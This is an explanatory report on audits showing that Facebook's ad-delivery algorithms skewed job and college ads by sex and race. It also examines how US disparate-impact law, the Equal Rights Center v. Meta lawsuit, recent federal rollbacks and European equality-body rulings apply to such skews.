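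Choosing reach rather than conversions as the ad's goal narrowed the gaps for all three kinds of job but did not remove them. An employer that asks for conversions may therefore unknowingly add to the skew. But a platform cannot blame that choice for the skew that remains when the employer asks only for as many viewers as possible. Korolova told The Intercept that past clicks might be the cause, in which case "Facebook may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach".

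### How much LinkedIn's result proves

LinkedIn's result is encouraging, and its one significant difference may well be due to chance. The probability that at least one of nine tests will be significant by chance alone is more than one in three.

The ads differed little in the share of impressions that went to women. In one of the three audiences, for example, women received 49 per cent of the impressions for Domino's, 54 per cent for Instacart, and 53 per cent for both Nvidia and Netflix. They received 52 per cent for the car dealer and 46 per cent for the jeweller, the opposite of what the existing workforces would suggest.

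But the LinkedIn tests were less sensitive. Facebook reports the sex of the people who saw an ad, but LinkedIn does not, so the researchers inferred each viewer's sex from the county LinkedIn reported, much as Ali and colleagues had inferred race from region. LinkedIn hides the location when a county has only one or two viewers, which removed between 31 and 44 per cent of the impressions for this audience. With the remaining impressions, the gap between Domino's and Instacart needed to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

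Matching errors could also have hidden a modest skew on LinkedIn. The researchers gave LinkedIn only first and last names, so it might have matched a man on the list with a namesake in a county where the researchers counted every viewer as a woman. Imana and colleagues show in later work on inferred demographics that such errors make audits underestimate skew. If a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women were counted as the wrong sex, a true gap of 8 points would look like 6.4 points, just too small for this audit to detect.

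Qualification is a poor explanation for the skew the audit found on Facebook, provided the paired jobs have the same requirements. That assumption is most doubtful for the sales jobs, because a car dealer may reasonably prefer someone who knows about cars. The audit also covered only three kinds of job, too few to show how common the problem was. Its results describe an older system, because in 2023 Meta extended to job ads its Variance Reduction System, software meant to reduce demographic gaps in ad delivery.

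### For-profit and public colleges

Meta's correction did not cover education. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied the same approach to race, pairing for-profit colleges with public ones. Black people made up 25 per cent of students at American for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public colleges. If Facebook's models had learned this pattern, they might show the for-profit ads to a larger share of Black users.

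The researchers chose colleges that were not very selective and offered part-time online degrees, so that neither school grades nor distance would matter much. Each had at least 5,000 students and already advertised on Meta's platforms.

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
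| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. Each pair went to an audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina, and the researchers inferred race from region, as Ali and colleagues had done. They repeated every test with the regions reversed.

The first ads used a logo or a picture of the campus, and the two colleges' headlines differed only in the name. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In one test of Strayer against Colorado State, the gap was 7 percentage points.

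The researchers then used the colleges' own ads. Most of the faces in the for-profit colleges' ads were Black and most of those in the public colleges' ads were white, so they chose one typical ad from each college. The gaps grew, and the skew was now significant for all three pairs. According to BestColleges' *Meta’s Algorithm Targets Black Users With ‘Predatory’ For-Profit College Ads*, the Colorado State ad's audience was 47 per cent Black, 11 percentage points less than Strayer's.

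The neutral ads are the better test of whether Facebook's software treats the colleges themselves differently, because results for the colleges' own ads also depend on which faces the colleges chose. The colleges' own ads are still a better guide to what users see.

The gap within a pair is also more reliable than the figure for any one ad. When the researchers used Florida and North Carolina instead of regions within one state, one for-profit ad's audience was about 52 per cent Black on the first list and 70 per cent on the reversed list. Some of this variation may come from differences in how people in the two states use the platform, which affect both ads in a pair.

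### When seeing the ad may be the harm

A third set of tests used DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Their ads also reached larger shares of Black users than the public universities' ads did, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. The audience for DeVry's ad was 52 per cent Black, compared with 44 per cent for Colorado State's.

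With a job ad, the usual concern is for people who do not see it, but an ad for a for-profit college may put the people who do see it at risk. Imana and colleagues cite research finding that students at these colleges default on loans more often, earn less and are less likely to be employed than comparable students elsewhere. These averages do not show that any of the advertised colleges harmed its students, but they are why the direction of the skew matters.

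Counting all college ads together would miss this problem. If equal numbers of people saw the DeVry and Colorado State ads, the combined audience would be about 48 per cent Black, which looks nearly balanced, even though Black users would see more ads for one college and white users more for the other.

The right correction may also depend on whether the ad benefits the people who see it. Showing a good job ad to fewer men without showing it to more women would be levelling down, which narrows the gap without helping anyone. But if a college leaves its students worse off, showing its ad to fewer Black users is an improvement even if no white user sees it instead.

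Because the ads were paired, the education audit rules out targeting, competition and differences in who was online as causes of the gap. It does not show that the colleges appealed equally to everyone. Black users might have been more likely to have heard of Strayer or to know a graduate, for example. The researchers could not measure such effects, but they tried to limit them by avoiding elite colleges and choosing voters at random. The Equal Rights Center, an American civil-rights group, has since sued Meta over the delivery of college ads (*ERC v. Meta Complaint*, 2025).

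### Training on past clicks

People can be familiar with a college because they saw its earlier advertising. For-profit colleges have long been accused of targeting minorities. If more Black users saw these colleges' ads and clicked on them, a model trained on those clicks would predict more interest from Black users.

*DPR* (2023) describes this kind of feedback loop in recommendation software. The system recommends certain items, collects people's responses and trains its next model on them. Recommended items have more recorded interactions, so the next model may predict that people like them and keep recommending them.

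The job ad in the earlier auction shows how this could preserve a mistake. The ad wins auctions only for users whose predicted click rate is above 1.7 per cent. Suppose men and women would both click 2 per cent of the time, but because of its past data the model predicts 2 per cent for men and 1.5 per cent for women. The ad then loses every auction for women, so the new data include nothing that could correct the estimate for them. Men click at the predicted rate, so an engineer who checked the model against the new data would find it accurate.

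The platform could discover the mistake by showing the ad to 10,000 randomly chosen women. It would expect 150 clicks and get about 200. By its own scores, it would lose about 2 cents each time it showed the job ad instead of the best rival ad, or $200 in total. *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via Adversarial Neural Networks* (2018), which studies click prediction in search advertising, says that a model would ideally be trained only on a large random sample, but that revenue is a central goal of such systems. It adds that models often rely on an ad's past click rate, which makes it hard for them to promote ads they have rarely shown.

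*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) simulates such a loop. The researchers took software that recommends academic papers and repeatedly trained it on users' responses to its own recommendations. Over time, it recommended fewer papers from other fields. When they corrected for users being more likely to come across some papers than others, the share from other fields stayed stable.

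Feedback loops in advertising do not always preserve a model's mistakes. Rival bids vary, so some women will usually see the job ad, and their clicks can gradually correct the model. A mistake is most likely to last when a group almost never sees a certain kind of ad. The audits of job and college ads fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the auditors did not observe how Facebook's models were trained.

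If women really do click less because of past exclusion, correcting the estimate would not help either, because an accurate model would still help keep the workforce male.

### Equally qualified, but equally interested?

Even if the jobs had the same requirements, the skew on Facebook might reflect a difference in which jobs men and women wanted. Women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, for example. The 2021 audit cannot rule this out, because it measured who saw the ads and not who wanted the jobs. If women generally preferred Instacart, one might have expected the same skew on LinkedIn, but LinkedIn's users differ from Facebook's and the tests there were less sensitive.

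This is the best remaining reply to the audits, but it needs evidence that only the platform can easily collect. The platform would have to show both ads to random groups of men and women. Without such a test, a platform that cites past clicks is relying on responses to ads it had already chosen to show those people.

Even a real difference in interest might justify only part of a skew, because auctions can exaggerate small differences, as in the earlier example with varying rivals. Reaching more people may also sacrifice fewer clicks than average click rates would imply. In *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, the quarter of impressions that came earliest in users' viewing histories produced nearly half of all clicks. This may be partly because people who see many ads differ from those who see few. But if repeated showings bring fewer clicks, an employer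 might lose few clicks by replacing a man's tenth showing with a woman's first.

### Clicks and benefits

Even an accurate prediction of clicks may not identify the people who would gain most from an ad. Suppose an employer shows a job ad 10,000 times to men and 10,000 times to women. Men click 200 times, and 5 per cent of those clicks lead to applications, for a total of 10. Women click 150 times, but 8 per cent of those clicks lead to applications, for a total of 12. A model would favour men if it predicted clicks, but women if it predicted applications.

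Something similar may have happened with the Google ads that Corpus and Koenecke studied, which promoted a state website with advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency ran two campaigns with the same ads, search terms and average daily budget. It asked Google to maximise clicks in one and conversions in the other, defining conversions as further clicks on useful links within the website.

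Men clicked on the ad at a higher rate in the first campaign, while women in the second were slightly more likely to go on to the useful links. Over 31 weeks, among users whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55 per cent of the impressions in the first campaign and just under 49 per cent in the second. The researchers could not establish the cause, and the second campaign had no consistent skew from week to week. But if men received more of the first campaign because they were more "relevant", they were more relevant only in the sense that they clicked more, and clicks were not what the agency ultimately wanted.

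Predicting applications or enrolments instead of clicks would often be better, but not enough for every opportunity ad. If a college leaves many of its students in debt and without better jobs, a model that accurately predicts who will enrol will direct ads to the people the college is most likely to harm.

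## When does United States law treat unequal delivery as discrimination?

A platform can break American discrimination law even if its model predicts very accurately who will enrol at a college. Deliberately steering an ad by race is disparate treatment. A neutral algorithm with unequal results is unlawful only if the relevant statute allows disparate-impact claims and covers platforms, and someone has the right to sue. Lawyers dispute all of these points for ad delivery, and no American court appears to have settled them after a full trial. Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to abandon disparate impact.

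### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

The disparate impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept its Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed this, the company began requiring a high-school diploma, two general aptitude tests, or both for the better jobs. In North Carolina, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White workers without diplomas were already doing the better jobs well. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company, regardless of its intent, because the company could not show that its requirements measured ability to do the work.

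In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that workers can still win if another selection method would serve the employer's needs with less harm. Congress wrote a version of the resulting test into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

1. The person suing identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is justified. An employer must show that it is job-related and necessary to the business.
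3. If the defendant succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, 2026). A Dallas non-profit had accused a state agency of awarding too many tax credits for low-cost housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court reasoned that the act's wording refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. For example, the act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

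The majority also set limits. The person suing must show that a particular policy caused the unequal numbers, and a defendant may keep a policy that it needs for a valid purpose. The non-profit lost when the case returned to the trial court because it had complained about the agency's general use of discretion and had not isolated a specific practice.

### The test applied to a delivery algorithm

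Suppose a woman sues over a job ad that a platform showed mostly to men. She may find it easier to identify a specific practice than the Dallas non-profit did, because the same software handles every auction, while hundreds of officials or managers may each use their discretion differently. The platform could still insist that she identify which part of the software caused the disparity. Under Title VII, a court can treat a whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis, as is true of many machine-learning systems.

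Paired-ad audits are good evidence of cause, but the platform could reply that its users created the disparity by clicking on different things. In *Inclusive Communities*, the majority wanted to protect defendants from liability for disparities "they did not create". The woman's best answer is that, even if users' clicks differ, the platform chose to deliver job ads according to predicted clicks.

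The size of the disparity can depend on the comparison. In one pair of ads from the college audit, Colorado State's audience was 47 per cent Black and Strayer's was 58 per cent. If equal numbers of Black and white users were eligible, Black users were 89 per cent as likely as white users to see the Colorado State ad, which passes the four-fifths test. But the Strayer ad reached 138 Black users for every 100 white users. Dividing the Colorado State ratio by the Strayer ratio (0.89/1.38) gives 0.64, which fails the test.

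The platform would justify the skew by saying that showing ads to people likely to respond gives advertisers better results and earns the platform revenue. A court would probably accept this as a legitimate aim, but the standard may be stricter for jobs. Duke Power lost because its tests did not measure ability to do the work, and a click predictor is not designed to measure it either. Clicks may also be a poor measure of interest. The Equal Rights Center's complaint against Meta cites a Muslim Public Affairs Council internship ad whose audience was 73 per cent male, although far more women than men apply to the programme.

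Many cases may depend on whether a less harmful alternative serves the defendant well enough. Suppose the current model brings 200 clicks for every 10,000 showings, with an audience that is 35 per cent female, and another version brings 196 clicks, with an audience that is 46 per cent female. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the official commentary on the federal credit rules, which until 2026 could excuse a practice if the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. A defendant could argue from that wording that 196 clicks are not as good as 200. Under the housing department's rule, the plaintiff must show only that another practice could serve the defendant's interest, so a court could more easily accept an alternative that brings slightly fewer clicks.

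Alternatives include optimising for reach or for completed applications instead of clicks. For college ads, Meta's Variance Reduction System is an obvious candidate, because the company already uses it on ads for housing, jobs and credit. But the person suing normally has to prove that an alternative would work, and she cannot see the model. She would need the platform's internal tests, which she can usually demand only after a judge has refused to dismiss her case.

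### Which laws reach a platform

Most American discrimination statutes apply to particular kinds of business, and lawmakers wrote the main federal ones before platforms existed.

| Law | Who must comply | Where a platform fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | People who deny housing or make it unavailable, and anyone who publishes a discriminatory housing ad | Probably covered, but untested at trial |
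| Title VII (employment) | Employers, unions and employment agencies | Covered for other companies' job ads only if it counts as an employment agency |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | Usually outside, unless it counts as referring applicants to lenders |
| Title VI | Programmes that receive federal money | Usually outside |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Businesses that serve people in the District of Columbia, even without premises there | Plausibly covered, according to a trial court |
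| California's Unruh Act | All business establishments | Covered, but generally only for intentional discrimination |

Among federal laws, the Fair Housing Act best fits unequal ad delivery. A platform may help make apartments unavailable to people who never learn of them, even though it does not rent them out itself. The Justice Department sued Meta under the act in 2022, but they settled, so no judge decided whether unequal delivery had violated it.

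For job ads, a platform could argue that it is not an employment agency because it sells advertising and does not recruit staff. The employer that bought the ad is clearly covered, and a court might treat the employer's decision to pay for clicks as the practice that caused the disparity. Older people face a further obstacle. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), two federal appeals courts held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination act. People who did not apply because they never saw the ad would probably have an even weaker claim.

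The credit statute has a similar gap, because it forbids "any creditor" to discriminate against "any applicant". Since the 1970s, regulators have partly filled this gap by forbidding lenders to discourage people from applying. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the credit rules, acknowledges in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld that prohibition in 2024.

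In education, Title VI would cover many of the colleges that advertise, but ordinarily not the platform that delivers their ads. The first major lawsuit over college ads therefore relied on local law.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center filed that lawsuit in the local court of Washington, D.C., in February 2025. Its complaint, which relies heavily on the college audit by Imana and colleagues, alleges that Meta disproportionately steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. Black users then miss information about public colleges and see ads for colleges whose students, according to the complaint, leave with the highest debts.

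The complaint first alleges that Meta intentionally uses race or proxies for it. The Equal Rights Center says that Meta can infer race from users' photographs, friends, neighbourhoods and membership of groups such as "DMV Black Entrepreneurs Network". It also says that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity. This is evidence that Meta could infer users' race, but not that its delivery models do so. The complaint also alleges that the delivery algorithm is a neutral practice with a disparate impact, a claim that does not require proof that the models infer race.

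The Equal Rights Center also makes a consumer-protection claim. Meta tells people that its system shows them relevant and valuable ads, and the group argues that this is misleading if the system delivers education ads partly by race. Under D.C. law, the group does not have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone believed the statements.

Meta asked the court to dismiss the whole case. On 24 July 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused. D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* answers each of the company's arguments:

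| Meta's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| The group had not identified consumers who could sue in their own right. | Black users in the District are a sufficient class, and D.C. law lets public-interest groups sue on consumers' behalf. |
| Only the Human Rights Act's provision on discriminatory ads could apply, and it barred the claim. | That provision concerns ads which indicate that a business will refuse people. This claim concerns steering. |
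| The group had alleged neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. | It had linked a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, to a disparity. |
| The group had not identified any misleading statements. | It had identified several, including statements about relevance. |
| Section 230 protects Meta. | The alleged harm comes from Meta's steering and not from the colleges' ads. |

This was a ruling on the pleadings, so the judge assumed the alleged facts were true and decided only whether they could support a legal claim. She did not find that Meta had discriminated. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, overstates the ruling by writing that the court held this was "archetypal" discrimination, because the judge used that word to describe the allegation.

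Meta had argued that the disparate impact claim failed because the group did not allege an *unjustified* impact, but the judge considered only whether the group had connected a practice to a disparity. She did not examine whether relevance justified the disparity or whether Meta had a less discriminatory alternative, so Meta could still win on either point.

The judge gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the lawsuit as ongoing, and no later ruling appears to have been published. If the case continues, the Equal Rights Center may obtain evidence that outside auditors have never had, such as Meta's own tests of how it delivers education ads by race.

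### Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. If a Facebook user libels someone, that person can sue the user but usually not Facebook. Meta argued that because the colleges had written the ads, a lawsuit over who saw them treated Meta as the publisher of other people's content.

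The D.C. Superior Court rejected Meta's immunity argument. Judge Williams followed a colleague's ruling in an earlier case against Meta, which held that the company is immune only for harms that come from particular third-party content. The Equal Rights Center objected to Meta's own tool for choosing the audience, so it did not matter that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads.

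This reasoning is strongest for the public-college ads, because the only alleged harm is that Black users see too few of them. It is weaker for the for-profit college ads, because part of the alleged harm depends on what those ads promote.

Other federal appeals courts disagree about whether choosing an audience by algorithm is part of publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one court held that Facebook remained a publisher when its software matched users with content. Another ruled similarly in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), in which the plaintiff blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a third court treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. None of these cases concerned discrimination in ads, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

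A platform's legal position is weaker when it provides tools that refer directly to protected traits. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman in California alleged that Facebook had kept life-insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. A state appeals court let her case proceed, holding that Section 230 did not protect Facebook on the facts she alleged, because the company had designed tools that sorted users by age and sex and had used both traits in its delivery algorithm. She also had to allege intentional discrimination, because the Unruh Act generally does not cover disparate impact. Her case is therefore a poor guide to how courts would treat an algorithm that has no record of users' sex.

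### Is missing an ad an injury?

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. Someone who complains about an ad they never saw will have difficulty showing such an injury.

Suppose a platform has a million male and a million female users in an ad's eligible audience, and shows the ad to 2,000 of the men and 1,000 of the women. If it had divided the same 3,000 people equally between the sexes, 1,500 women would have seen the ad, so 500 women missed it because of the skew. Nobody can identify those 500 among the 999,000 women who did not see it. The skew lowered each woman's chance of seeing the ad from 0.15 to 0.1 per cent. If one of them sues, the defendant will argue that she would almost certainly have missed the ad anyway.

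Courts have reached different results in cases about targeting, where the exclusion is more explicit. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic woman in New York, searched for housing on Facebook and alleged that a white friend using the same search criteria saw more ads, in areas Vargas preferred. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), a ruling that is not binding precedent, a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal of her case. It accepted that losing information about homes she was looking for could be an injury, and held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook's targeting tools at that stage.

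Neuhtah Opiotennione, an older woman in the Washington area, sued companies that managed blocks of flats, alleging that they had told Facebook not to show their ads to older users. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* (2025), another federal appeals court held that she lacked standing because she had not shown that the exclusion injured her personally.

The two rulings can be reconciled, because Vargas described an actual search and compared her results with someone else's. But ordinary users rarely have such a comparison. A person has a stronger argument for standing if she can show that she was looking for the kind of home or job advertised at the time.

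State courts can apply more generous rules about who can sue. The D.C. consumer statute let the Equal Rights Center sue on behalf of Black users as a class without identifying anyone who had missed a particular ad. Government agencies can also sue to enforce the law without having been harmed themselves. If agencies stop bringing disparate-impact cases, individual users are poorly placed to replace them because they may have to show that they missed a particular ad.

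### What federal agencies changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review their regulations. It cannot, however, repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

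| Area | What changed in 2025 and 2026 | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | The housing department proposed repealing its regulation. | The Fair Housing Act and *Inclusive Communities* |
| Employment | Disparate impact became a low priority for federal enforcement. | The three-step test in Title VII and workers' own lawsuits |
| Credit | The CFPB removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact. | The ban on intentional discrimination; courts have yet to decide whether the statute itself covers disparate impact |
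| Federally funded programmes | Several departments repealed their disparate-impact regulations. | The ban on intentional discrimination |

The change was most complete for federally funded programmes. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, so only the government could enforce them. The Justice Department repealed its regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's final rule doing the same. Once a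 department repeals its regulation, even the government can no longer use it to challenge an unintended disparity. Since these rules bind organisations that receive federal money, they matter more to a university that buys ads than to the platform that delivers them.

For housing, the repeal does not seem to be final. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting the regulation that sets out the test, which it adopted in 2013. HUD tried to narrow the regulation in 2020, but a federal court blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. In an August notice, HUD (2026) still called the January repeal a proposal and added a plan to remove disparate impact from its Title VI rules. HUD has also withdrawn guidance documents, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit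 Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a briefing for landlords that describes these actions as a significant change in enforcement priorities.

Under the credit rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the CFPB takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. NCLC reports that a lender may still break the law by using neutral criteria as proxies, but only if it designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a protected group. This proxy prohibition would not cover a lender whose model simply found that the football page in the earlier example predicted clicks.

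The rule also narrows what counts as discouraging applicants. The old commentary covered a lender's "acts or practices", which could include the choice of who received an ad. The new rule covers only statements and images, and encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging people outside that group. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, predicts that lenders will be able to exclude people from credit ads because of a protected trait. That may be too strong, since NCLC notes that other laws against intentional discrimination remain, including the Fair Housing Act for mortgages. But someone whom a lender excludes from receiving an ad for a credit card or car loan now has a much weaker claim under the credit rules.

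### The case for the changes and the replies

The government's broadest argument is that the law should guarantee equal opportunity and not equal outcomes. According to the executive order, disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever groups' results differ. HUD adds that organisations have to investigate disparities they may not know about and then feel pressure to balance the numbers by treating people differently because of race, so the law seems to forbid and require the same conduct. HUD also agrees with the order that fear of lawsuits stops employers from choosing staff on merit.

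The claim about a presumption conflicts with the three-step test, which requires more than unequal numbers. The Dallas non-profit lost its case even after the Supreme Court had accepted its legal theory.

The concern about balancing is more serious, because a platform worried about lawsuits might equalise every audience by race and sex. Whether that would be lawful is a separate dispute, but the test does not always require such balancing. For example, a platform could switch from predicting clicks to predicting completed applications. That applies the same rule to everyone and may reduce the skew without using anyone's race or sex to choose who sees the ad.

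The government also makes narrower arguments about who should interpret the law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. HUD argues that its regulation has therefore lost much of its value and gives people an outdated picture of the law, and that repealing it would not affect anyone's rights. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that courts would have to decide when claims are valid without guidance from the regulation. In ad delivery cases, judges could each develop their own answer to how good an alternative must be.

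The dispute over credit depends more on the words of the statute. The CFPB argues that the credit act lacks the language about effects found in the housing and employment laws. Its critics reply that Congress intended the courts to apply *Griggs*. A 1976 Senate report mentions the case, and the CFPB acknowledges that a House report supports disparate-impact claims. NCLC adds that regulators and courts had accepted such claims for 50 years, and that Congress amended the act several times without stopping them. The history favours the critics, but the lack of explicit wording gives the agency a real argument.

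The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the credit rule in May 2026. The alliance argues that the rule increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The publication expects an appeal whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

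### What states still allow

States have their own discrimination laws, which federal agencies cannot repeal. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on housing, lending, employment, education and health care. They said that federal and state civil-rights protections remain in force and that they will continue to enforce them, according to NFHA (2026). In May 2026, Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its housing law. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law.

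State courts also do not have to follow the CFPB's reading of the federal credit act when they interpret their own statutes. Local law can be useful too, as in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, because the D.C. statutes cover online businesses and education ads and allow a group to sue on behalf of users. Brody sees state consumer-protection law as a way for attorneys general to act against discriminatory algorithms while federal enforcement declines.

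State law has limits too. The executive order directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, so some of these rules may be challenged in court. Protection also varies widely between states. NCLC counts seven credit-discrimination statutes in California, but someone in Mississippi who is never shown a credit-card ad has no such state statute to rely on.

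## How have European equality bodies judged skewed job ads?

American agencies are abandoning disparate impact, but every European Union country must still ban the European equivalent, indirect discrimination, in employment. In 2025 two equality bodies (public authorities that handle discrimination complaints) applied this ban to job ads on Facebook. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) both found indirect discrimination by sex. Their decisions, which are not binding, relied on test ads that campaigners had bought and did not require the campaigners to show how Meta's software worked.

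### Who has to explain a skew

EU Directive 2006/54, on the equal treatment of men and women at work, defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other. Such a practice is unlawful even if nobody intended the disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

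Suppose a platform shows an ad for mechanics mostly to men because men are more likely to click on it. The neutral practice is delivery by predicted clicks, and women's disadvantage is that fewer of them learn about the job. The platform could say that it aims to show people relevant ads and avoid wasting the employer's money, which is probably a legitimate aim. It would then have to show that predicting clicks finds people who want the job, and that it could not find them with a smaller skew. Cost alone is unlikely to justify the skew. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would be more expensive.

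Complainants must first establish facts from which a court or equality body may presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who must prove that it did not discriminate, which includes showing that the practice was necessary. Under the American test, by contrast, the person suing must identify a less discriminatory alternative.

This rule helps most when only the defendant knows how a decision was made. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men, and the pay system was too opaque for them to tell why. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove its system was not discriminatory. People who are not shown a job ad are in much the same position, since they cannot see the platform's predictions or the competing bids.

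European law can also cover discrimination that has no identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company had said publicly that it would not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin. The Court of Justice treated this as discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward. The Dutch and French complaints also came from organisations, not from someone who had missed a particular job.

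### The Global Witness experiments

The evidence came from Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain. It placed Facebook ads for real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. After about a week, it checked who had seen them, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), an interview by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's-rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann.

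Global Witness first ran the test in the United Kingdom, where it did not ask Facebook to favour either sex. Later tests covered France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa as well, as Ekklesia reported. These are some of the results:

| Job advertised | Where | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | United Kingdom, first test | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | United Kingdom, first test | 95% women |
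| Pilot | United Kingdom, first test | 75% men |
| Psychologist | United Kingdom, first test | 77% women |
| Mechanic | Six countries combined | 91% men |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries combined | 79% women |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Childcare worker | France | 94% women |
| Pilot | France | 85% men |

Similar skews had appeared in an earlier European experiment. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an ad for truck drivers that Facebook showed to 4,864 men and 386 women, an audience that was 93 per cent male.

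As with the American ads for lumber and cashier jobs, price alone cannot easily explain why these ads skewed in opposite directions, so Facebook's software was probably responding to their content.

But Global Witness, unlike Imana and colleagues in the United States, did not pair jobs that required the same qualifications. This matters for trades that few women have trained in. If 95 per cent of a country's qualified mechanics were men, an audience that was 91 per cent male would include a larger share of women than the trade does. Differences in qualifications are a less convincing explanation for the skew in the Dutch receptionist ad, because many receptionist jobs require no specialised training.

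This would be a serious gap in a scientific study, but it matters less in a discrimination case because the complainants only have to establish a presumption of discrimination. Meta could have answered with its own data on who was qualified for the jobs or interested in them, which outsiders do not have.

### The Dutch decision

In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann asked the Dutch institute to examine whether Meta's algorithm discriminated by sex and age. The institute answered in Opinion 2025-17 on 18 February 2025.

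The defendant was Meta Platforms Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for Facebook's advertising in Europe. It argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, it also acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used people's sex, age, location and interests. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports more cautiously that Meta accepted that data on sex can be part of the algorithm. A Meta spokesperson told the press that the company did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the complaint concerned delivery rather than targeting.

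Meta was not the employer, so the institute had to explain why equal-treatment law applied to the company. Its reasoning is described in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, an account by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. Offering job ads on Facebook is a service to its users, and service providers must not discriminate by sex when providing a service. Meta was therefore responsible for its own choice of audience, whatever the employer had requested.

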